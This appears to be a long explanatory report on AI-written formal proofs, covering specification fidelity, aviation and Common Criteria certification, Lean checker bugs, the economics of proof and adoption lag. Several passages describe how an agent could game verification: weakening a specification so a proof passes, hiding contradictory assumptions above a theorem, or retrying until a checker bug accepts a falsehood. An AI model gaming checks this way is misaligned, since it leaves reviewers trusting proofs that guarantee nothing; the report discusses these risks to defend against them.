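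That last condition matters because a broken proof may mean either that the programmer introduced a bug or that they changed the program's behaviour on purpose and left the specification out of date. An agent told only to make the proof pass could do so by weakening the specification. When KVerus failed on 5 of 15 steps in a model of page locking, Liu and colleagues found that the specification was at fault and that people had to correct it.

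### What still waits for people and releases

AI already shortens the proof work in integration. Agents can write the hints for annotated code, prove programs after translation and, in at least some cases, restore a proof after a tool update. The speed of repair may matter more than the savings in labour. If Verus updates make a repair necessary every three weeks and each repair takes four weeks, the proof falls further behind with each update and the team eventually abandons it. If a repair takes a day, the proof stays current. Faster repair may therefore make no difference until it is fast enough to keep up with updates, when it can let a team maintain a proof that it could not maintain before.

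The rest of the work depends on the product's own schedule. For SymCrypt, the move to Rust raised problems that proofs could not solve. Some older platforms have no Rust compiler. Rust usually builds a library into each program that uses it, so an urgent security fix would mean recompiling all of those programs. The US government's certification rules for cryptography are also written for separate shared libraries. The team developed a Rust-to-C compiler to get around some of these problems, but after careful evaluation decided to ship the compiled Rust directly.

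Review also takes people's time. The Asterinas developers reviewed KVerus's proofs of 23 functions before accepting them, and some of the proofs benefited from tidying by hand. These proofs make up about a fifth of the proof code in the memory manager. Apple has verified a cryptographic library. According to Inc. Russia, Apple's engineers are cautious about updating the code because audits take so long.

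Wilson, who profits from testing code after it is written, told Fortune that AI has sped up a part of software development, writing code, that was "never the slow part or the hard part". The remark would be too strong for proofs, because their upkeep used to be slow largely because people had to repair them by hand. It better fits the move to a new kernel or language. Agents can help write the drivers and connecting code, but each product still has to go through its own tests and release, and a team halfway through a release will usually wait for the next one to switch.

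## Who accepts a proof as evidence and who pays for one

A company may gain little from a finished, up-to-date proof if its certifier won't accept it or its customers won't pay for it. The authorities that certify aircraft and secure hardware had rules for accepting proofs before language models could write proofs.

### Proof instead of tests in aviation

Airliner software must meet the objectives in DO-178C, a standard aviation authorities use for certification. It came out in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. NASA notes that applicants can now get credit for formal methods without justifying them as an "alternative method". *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) explains that proof may replace certain forms of testing, and that Airbus and Dassault Aviation found it cost-effective. Airbus, for example, uses formal tools to calculate the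 longest time a program can take and the most stack memory it can use.

The method must be sound. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, quotes the rule that a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". A bug finder that misses some errors and then reports the code as clean would not qualify.

Applicants who replace unit tests with proof also have to make up for lost information. When engineers test software, they record which parts of the code ran. Code that no test reached may be useless, or may do something that no requirement mentions. A proof doesn't run the code, so it produces no such record. These applicants therefore have four more objectives to meet, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, and can meet them with a combination of proof and review. In substance, they have to show that the proof covers every requirement in full, that the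 set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows and no unneeded parts. Agents that write proofs faster don't settle whether the requirements are complete, because that is a question of fidelity.

Several years after the rules allowed proof, people were still working out how to use them. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that the agency expected applicants to need more guidance than DO-333 gave them, and in 2012 it commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. An applicant who relies on a tool's output without checking it in some other way must also qualify the tool, which means documenting that it does its job. NASA observed that formal-methods tools had rarely been qualified, and from 2014 to 2016 it paid for simulated qualifications of two of them to see whether it was feasible.

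The qualification rule should favour proof agents. If a qualified checker examines every finished proof, the applicant does not have to trust the agent, so by the same logic only the checker needs qualifying. But DO-333 predates proof agents, so an applicant would be wise to agree on this reading with the authority before starting a project that depends on it.

### What security evaluators check

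The main standard for security products is the Common Criteria, which has seven assurance levels. To reach the sixth, chip makers need a formal model of the product's security policy, which sets out who may do what with its data. CLEARSY's *Common Criteria standard* (2026) describes the company's work on such models, which provide formal evidence that a product complies with its policy. The model is far less detailed than the product's code, so a certificate at this level does not mean that anyone has proved the code correct.

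In 2021, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and Inria, the research institute where Coq (now called Rocq) originated, published detailed rules for the proofs themselves. *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* covers several ways a proof can pass the checker and still be worthless.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The proof skips a step | Developers may not use the commands that accept a goal without proof |
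| The proof rests on a doubtful axiom | Evaluators have Coq list everything the main theorems assume, and developers may use only logical axioms from the standard library |
| Assumptions about the product's surroundings contradict one another | Developers must give an example in which all the assumptions are true |
| A plug-in or an altered file has misled Coq | Evaluators recheck the compiled files with a separate program, which loads no plug-ins |
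| The checker has a known bug | Evaluators compare the Coq version with a list of critical bugs |

ANSSI and Inria illustrate the rule on contradictory assumptions with an access-control system. The developer assumes that the system can merge two permissions, and that the merged permission allows an action exactly when at least one of the originals did. To show that the assumptions are compatible, the developer represents permissions and actions as whole numbers. A permission allows every action whose number is no larger than its own, and merging two permissions gives the larger one. All the assumptions hold for these numbers. This numerical model need not resemble the real product, because it only has to show that the assumptions can be true together. If the assumptions contradicted each other, Coq would accept a proof of anything, including that the product is secure.

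A definition can cause a similar problem. A developer might define a binary tree as a node with two smaller trees below it and forget to allow for a tree with nothing below it. Nobody can then build a tree, because each one needs two others first. Every statement about "all trees" is then true, but only because no trees exist.

None of the rules in the table depends on who wrote the proof. But ANSSI and Inria also devote a chapter to writing proofs that evaluators can read, and its guidance will be harder to apply to proofs as long as the ones agents produce.

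### Reading a proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional proof. At 50 lines a minute, a person would need almost three working years to read it. The next day, Lean's developers said they had run the proof through the checker and had "full confidence" in it.

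A reviewer can leave nearly all of such a proof to the machine, but still has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, and decide whether to trust everything the proof does not cover. For the Riemann hypothesis this is little work, because the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. Software requires more reading, and better proof agents don't shorten the texts that have to be read. The essential specification for Microsoft's SymCrypt has 2,827 lines, and the Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description.

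In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) offered a rule of thumb that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute also warned that an AI could make a bad proof look good simply by placing contradictory assumptions above the theorem, where a reader who looks only at the theorem would miss them.

Comparator, the separate checking tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be deceptive, also isolates the kernel from the program that built the proof. Users can add a second checker, nanoda, which other programmers wrote in a different language (*Comparator*, Reservoir, Lean's package index).

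### Bugs in the checkers

Lean's developers fixed two bugs in July 2026 that show what these precautions can and cannot do. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept a falsehood, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents.

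The other bug, which Ramana Kumar used for his false proof of the Collatz conjecture, also got past Comparator. The kernel failed to check part of the definition of certain nested data types. nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited both bugs. Anyone with an out-of-date copy of nanoda could have seen two separately written checkers accept the same falsehood. Listing the false proof's axioms would not have exposed the problem either, because the proof used none, according to the vulnerability record published by Rapid7.

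Two checkers still protect well against accidents, since an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a different bug in each, but they protect less well against an agent that keeps trying until something passes. The practical answer is to use current versions and recheck old proofs after every fix, as with proofs that passed on 27 July and needed another run on 28 July.

Rechecking proofs is getting faster. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, had 36 entries on 28 November 2026, some of them versions of the same program. The official kernel needed 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Lean's mathematical library, while the fastest entry needed 63 seconds. But nine of the entries accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the test set. The official kernel rejected them all, which shows that it resists the tricks people have collected so far. The checkers are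 also less independent than their number suggests. One well-known checker, lean4lean, is derived directly from the official kernel, so it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs, according to the Arena's website.

### Why a cheap proof may still not sell

Certification affects only a small part of the software industry. Everywhere else, a developer will pay for a proof only if it saves or earns more than it costs. Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so part of what a proof saves goes to them rather than to the developer who pays for it.

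Suppose the bugs in a component will cost its users $400,000 and its developer $40,000. A $100,000 proof that prevents all of them would save users and the developer more than its price in total, but the developer would lose money by buying it alone. If agents reduce the price to $20,000, the developer gains too. But suppose $5,000 of testing would prevent 90% of the losses. After testing, a proof would save the developer only another $4,000, so even $20,000 would be too much. If the developer had to compensate users, the proof would save it $44,000 after testing and would be worth buying again.

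Cheaper proof therefore competes with cheaper testing, and AI improves both. Models already find many bugs by reviewing code, and investors are backing better tests. AAP's *Jane Street Leads Antithesis's $105M Series A*, a company press release, says that Antithesis's simulations can reproduce any failure exactly. Engineers can use the service without writing a full specification. The method also has a record of industrial use. Lazarus (2026) traces it to FoundationDB, a database company that Apple bought in 2015, where Antithesis's chief executive first worked on it.

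AI could also increase the demand for proof, because it writes so much code. *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a Carnegie Mellon study that found AI coding tools can speed up development but lower code quality. This gives some support to Kleppmann's expectation that people will prefer a proof to line-by-line review.

Attacks are the other reason. Metz presents verification as a defence against AI systems that find and exploit flaws at great speed, and CNA reports that researchers recently used AI to uncover critical bugs in the programming language PHP, which led to a worldwide rush to install patches. When attackers can search with less effort, a flaw that might have stayed hidden for years becomes an immediate threat. Defenders can run the same searches and fix what they find, but they can't know when they have found everything.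 A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, within the limits of its specification. According to Inc. Russia, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, also considers verification an important but incomplete line of defence.

These are good reasons for buyers to want proofs, but there is little evidence that buyers have begun to ask for them. The people making the case are mostly founders and investors. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) quotes two partners at Menlo Ventures, which led the investment in Axiom, who say that every business shipping AI-generated code is accepting an unknown risk. A tender or contract that required a machine-checked proof because of AI-written code or AI-driven attacks would be much stronger evidence of demand.

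### Money and trials

Investors have put $629 million into &Truth, Axiom and Harmonic. &Truth has raised $70 million, and Harmonic has raised $295 million in three rounds. Axiom raised $64 million in October 2025 and another $200 million in March 2026, when it had about 20 employees and investors valued it at $1.6 billion.

This funding reflects what investors expect, and not all of it was for software. Axiom and Harmonic both started with mathematics. Silicon Valley Daily's *Harmonic Lands $100 Million Series B* (2025) quotes Harmonic's chief executive in July 2025 promoting Aristotle for verifying existing code. Harmonic announced support for C programs and Verilog chip designs 15 months later, after it had raised all of the $295 million.

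The money moves people from research into companies quickly. Inc. Russia reports that Ilya Sergey, who verified the Move borrow checker, is now chief scientist of &Truth, and that Chuyue Sun, whose team built CryptoProver, joined the company in August 2026. Researchers behind two of the best-known demonstrations of AI-written proofs therefore now have a commercial interest in the method.

Trials are better evidence than investment, because someone has to spend working time on them. Inc. Russia says that chip makers, including Nvidia, are testing Harmonic's Aristotle. Nvidia isn't an ordinary customer, because its venture capital arm has invested in Harmonic. Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on OSS-Verify, already had customers, including AI laboratories, when it raised $6 million. VentureBeat reports that one company used Theorem's technology to turn a 1,500-page specification into 16,000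 lines of code. A trial can still end without a purchase, and none of these reports says that a customer now maintains the proofs as part of a product.

OSS-Verify is a borderline case. The libraries it covers are widely used, but the proofs came from outside the projects and apply to a build for one kind of processor. The proofs would become part of the product if the libraries' maintainers reran them for each release.

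### Proofs behind shipped products

Amazon, Microsoft and Apple have gone further. Amazon's Clean Rooms service lets companies analyse shared data without revealing individual records by adding random noise to the results. The noise has to follow an exact mathematical distribution, which ordinary computer arithmetic only approximates. An attack by the researcher Ilya Mironov exploited this kind of gap. According to Lean's developers, Clean Rooms uses SampCert, a set of noise generators with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. One of them runs over twice as fast as the equivalent in a standard library, so the proof did not require slower code. This account is not Amazon's own, although Lean's creator works there, and Lean's developers do not mention AI in connection with SampCert.

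Microsoft's SymCrypt is the clearest case of production code verified with AI-written proofs, because the verified Rust includes algorithms Microsoft already ships or is preparing to ship. Lean's developers quote Son Ho, who works on the project, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

Apple has the largest number of users. Its cryptographic library, corecrypto, runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices. On 22 May 2026, Apple published its code for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant algorithm for digital signatures, together with proofs that the code follows the official standards.

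The proofs use several tools because no single one met Apple's needs. Engineers first translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptography, and used a tool called SAW to confirm that the two versions match. A program that Galois built for Apple then translated the Cryptol into Isabelle. The engineers translated the standards into Isabelle by hand and used it to prove, in more than 50,000 steps, that the code agrees with them. Finally, they proved that each assembly routine for Apple's processors does the same as the C routine it replaces. They still assume the compiler is correct, and they rely on tests for some ML-DSA message sizes that SAW could not handle.

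The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, have produced wrong results without the tests detecting them. It also uncovered an error in a proof by someone outside Apple. Apple had been verifying chip designs for more than 15 years and cryptography since 2019, so it already had specialists and was already using Isabelle when the work began.

Apple describes the effort as a tremendous investment of time and expertise, and does not credit AI. It says it did the work because of the number of devices at risk, the novelty of the mathematics and the bugs that other companies had shipped in earlier kinds of cryptography. The most widely deployed of these proofs is therefore evidence that a large company will pay the pre-AI price for verification when a bug would do enough harm, but not that AI lowered the price or created the demand.

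Amazon, Microsoft and Apple also had the advantage of controlling the products that contain the proved code, so they could decide for themselves how far to trust a proof and could keep whatever it saved. Most suppliers lack that control, and one that sells a component to an airline or a bank has to persuade someone else that the proof is worth paying for.

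## How much of the lag cheaper proof can remove

How much time cheaper proof saves depends mainly on how much of the lag came from proof labour in the first place. Suppose an adoption lag lasts *T* years, proof labour accounts for a share *p* of that time, and AI makes the proof work *s* times faster. Then

new lag = *T* × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The time spent on everything else, (1 − *p*) × *T*, stays the same, and only the time spent on proof shrinks. This is a version of Amdahl's law, which goes back to Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). In computing, speeding up one part of a program can save no more time than the program spends on that part.

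For a lag of 20 years, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the lag due to proof (*p*) | New lag if proof is ten times faster | New lag if proof is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.4 years | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 11 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 5.6 years | 4 years |

The shares are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *p*. But the table shows that *p* matters more than the exact speed-up. The 2026 projects reported ratios from about four, for the Move borrow checker, to about 220, for CryptoProver. If *p* is 0.5, a factor of four reduces the 20-year lag to 12.5 years, and a factor of 220 to just over 10.

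*p* is a share of elapsed time, which can differ greatly from the share of labour. Proof took 80% of the work on the seL4 kernel itself, but only about four of the ten years between the start of the verification and the demonstration flights, so *p* was at most about 0.4 over that period.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who work with AI agents. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and people have to specify the ones an agent cannot guess. Automatic checking can remove most of the effort of inspecting the agent's work, but not the effort of specifying those decisions. In a simulation where 30% of the decisions were new to the agent, a more capable agent cut human effort by more than half, yet a task twice as large still took people about twice as long. Liang acknowledges that the simulation only works out the model's assumptions.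 If one high-level choice settles many smaller ones, or if the agent learns during the task, effort could grow more slowly than the task.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the steps as sequential. Suppose proof takes 10 years of a 20-year lag and other work takes 16, with six years of overlap. With *p* at 0.5, the formula gives a lag of 11 years once proof is ten times faster. But the other work still takes 16 years, so the real lag is 16 or 17. Overlap therefore makes the formula underestimate the lag, unless *p* counts only the time when all other work is waiting for the proof.

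But quick proof attempts can shorten the lag further, because earlier feedback can speed up specification too. If specification takes another 20% of the lag and becomes twice as fast, the new lag in the *p* = 0.5 example is 9 years instead of 11.

Some evidence supports such savings, though it doesn't come from proof. In a case Abu Nassar and Farchi describe, having AI review a specification before generating any code took about a sixth as long as their first approach, and the first version of the code was correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a trial at BMW in which AI turned written feature requests into scenarios describing how an app should behave. Practitioners reported that this often saved a full developer-day per feature. Formal specifications are much more precise than scenarios, so the saving may not carry over to them.

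Each verified component can also make the next one easier to verify, which shortens later lags more than the first. Microsoft's SLAM, a checker for Windows device drivers, is an example. It checks rules such as "a driver must not acquire the same lock twice without releasing it in between". Once someone has written a rule, SLAM can apply it to thousands of drivers. According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a senior manager remarked that writing the rules took a PhD. After the team wrote guidelines in 2007, ordinary engineers and summer interns learned to do it. Of the roughly 210 rules released with Windows 7 in 2009, formal-verification experts had written only 60. The designers of a newer driver interface also changed the interface when they could not express a rule naturally.

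More proofs also mean more specifications to review, which lengthens the lag. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing ordinary AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. For verified code, Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes that people review only the specification. Hickey estimates that this would cut the attention spent on review by more than 90%, but has not measured it. Even if the estimate is right, a team that verifies ten times as many components could have about as much to review as before. Verified code also costs more to generate. On five Rust components, an agent that had to specify and verify its code cost up to 2.9 times as much as one that did not.

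The formula also assumes that the lag would have ended anyway. Some software would never have been verified at the old cost, and cheaper proof could mean that it eventually is. This may be the most important benefit that the formula leaves out. But verifying more software need not shorten the lag for software that companies would have verified anyway. Liang mentions a similar counterpoint to Amdahl's law, called Gustafson's law, which is that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time.

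### What followed when solvers became fast

Verification has become much easier before. A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. To check a chip, a tool can write a formula that is true exactly when the design breaks a rule. If no values satisfy the formula, the design follows the rule in every case the formula covers.

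Trying every combination of values is impossible for large designs, so solvers guess a value, work out what follows from it, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Modern solvers also record which combination of values caused the contradiction, so they don't try it again. *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success* (Malik and Zhang, 2009) shows that on one set of hardware and software verification problems, the best solver of 2007 was more than 500 times as fast as a solver from 2000.

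Chip makers began using the new solvers quickly. In 1999 researchers published a way to use them for bounded model checking, which looks for errors that can occur within a fixed number of steps. *Benefits of Bounded Model Checking at an Industrial Setting* (Copty, Fix and colleagues, 2001) described the method's use at Intel. According to its abstract, one of the tools checked real Pentium 4 designs without manual tuning. The lag between publication of the method and its use on real designs was therefore about two years. Malik and Zhang report that SAT solvers were widely used in commercial chip-design tools by 2009.

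Formal verification spread more slowly among chip projects. Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* reports that 19% of projects used it in 2007, 29% in 2010 and about 32% in 2012, though the earlier surveys may have counted some answers about a different technique. More recently, Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* reported that more than a third of projects used formal property checking, in which engineers state the rules a design must follow. These figures do not form a reliable trend, especially since Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that surveys from 2024 onward recruited participants differently.

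In the older surveys, the techniques that required the least from users grew fastest. Automatic formal applications derive the properties to prove from the design, so engineers need no special training. Siemens reports that their adoption rose by 62% between 2012 and 2014, while adoption of property checking grew only slightly. Siemens (2019) reports annual growth since 2012 of 9.2% for the automatic applications and 5.4% for property checking, which compounds to about 70% and 37% over six years.

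Software followed a similar course. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (2004) dates the SLAM project to early 2000. In 2002, the Windows division formed a team to turn it into a product. During the development of Windows 7, released in 2009, Microsoft required its own drivers to pass the check. The check found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though developers ran it after all their other tools. Going from research project to required check took about nine years. Besides improving the proof engine, the team had to write the rules to check, model the parts of Windows that drivers call, and fit the tool into the way developers build drivers.

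In *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream* (2007), Rushby observed that the formal methods that industry had adopted were mostly automatic tools that checked built-in properties. He thought the main obstacle to checking more revealing properties was persuading programmers to specify them, because programmers had seen little reward for the effort.

With a 500-fold speed-up, *p*/*s* is almost zero, so by the formula nearly all of the remaining lag comes from other work. That is too simple for these cases, because the solvers improved gradually and part of the lag was spent waiting for better ones. Still, the precedent suggests that when proof takes much less effort, first use can follow within a few years where engineers already know what to check, but adoption across the rest of a field takes much longer. Language models might shorten the lag more than solvers did, since they can also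 help write the specifications.

### Three kinds of software

The likely value of *p* varies with the kind of software. In the estimates below, the lag starts when researchers publish a method that can verify the software, so it includes the time spent writing the proof. The ranges are judgements based on the historical cases, not measurements.

| Software | End of the lag | Likely binding constraint once proof is cheap | Estimated *p* | Share of the lag left if proof is ten times faster |
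|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library with a published standard | First product release with the proved code | Review and release | 0.6–0.8 | 28–46% |
| Certified flight-control system | Service on a certified aircraft | Certification and the aircraft's schedule | 0.1–0.3 | 73–91% |
| Ordinary business application | Routine use by ordinary development teams | Agreeing on a specification | 0.1–0.4 | 64–91% |

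**Cryptographic library.** A standard supplies most of the specification, and the quick adoption of HACL* suggests that little else causes delay once the proof exists. If proof became ten times faster, a three-year lag would fall to 10 to 17 months. The value of *p* is unlikely to be much above 0.8, because people still have to review the theorem statements, test the code and wait for a release. *p* would be lower for a company that first had to move its library to another programming language, as Microsoft is doing with SymCrypt.

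**Flight-control system.** Neither SCADE nor Astrée depends mainly on hand-written proofs, so proof labour can't explain much of their 15-year and 26-year lags at Airbus. A manufacturer also has to agree on the evidence with the certification authority and fit the work into a years-long aircraft programme. Liang's model treats regulatory approval as a delay on top of the mental work, and so excludes it.

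Airbus may have chosen automatic tools because manual proof was too expensive, in which case the history of those tools understates the effect of proof labour on stronger guarantees. That is a good reason not to set *p* at zero, but even at 0.3, a tenfold speed-up in proof would only reduce a 15-year lag to about 11 years.

**Business application.** The estimate is least certain here because program proof is still not routine in ordinary software 57 years after Hoare's 1969 paper, so there is no completed lag from which to estimate *p*. It could be as high as 0.4, because proof used to be so expensive that hardly any business would consider it, and so no one has found out how much the other obstacles matter. But it could be low if disputed or changing requirements cause most of the delay. AI-written code makes clear requirements more important. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone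 No Longer Scales* observed that models turn a weak specification into weak code without raising the objections an experienced engineer would.

Suppose routine use in business software is still 20 years away, and that proof accounts for 20% of the wait and specification for 40%. Making proof ten times faster would save 3.6 years, slightly less than the 4 years saved by making specification twice as fast.
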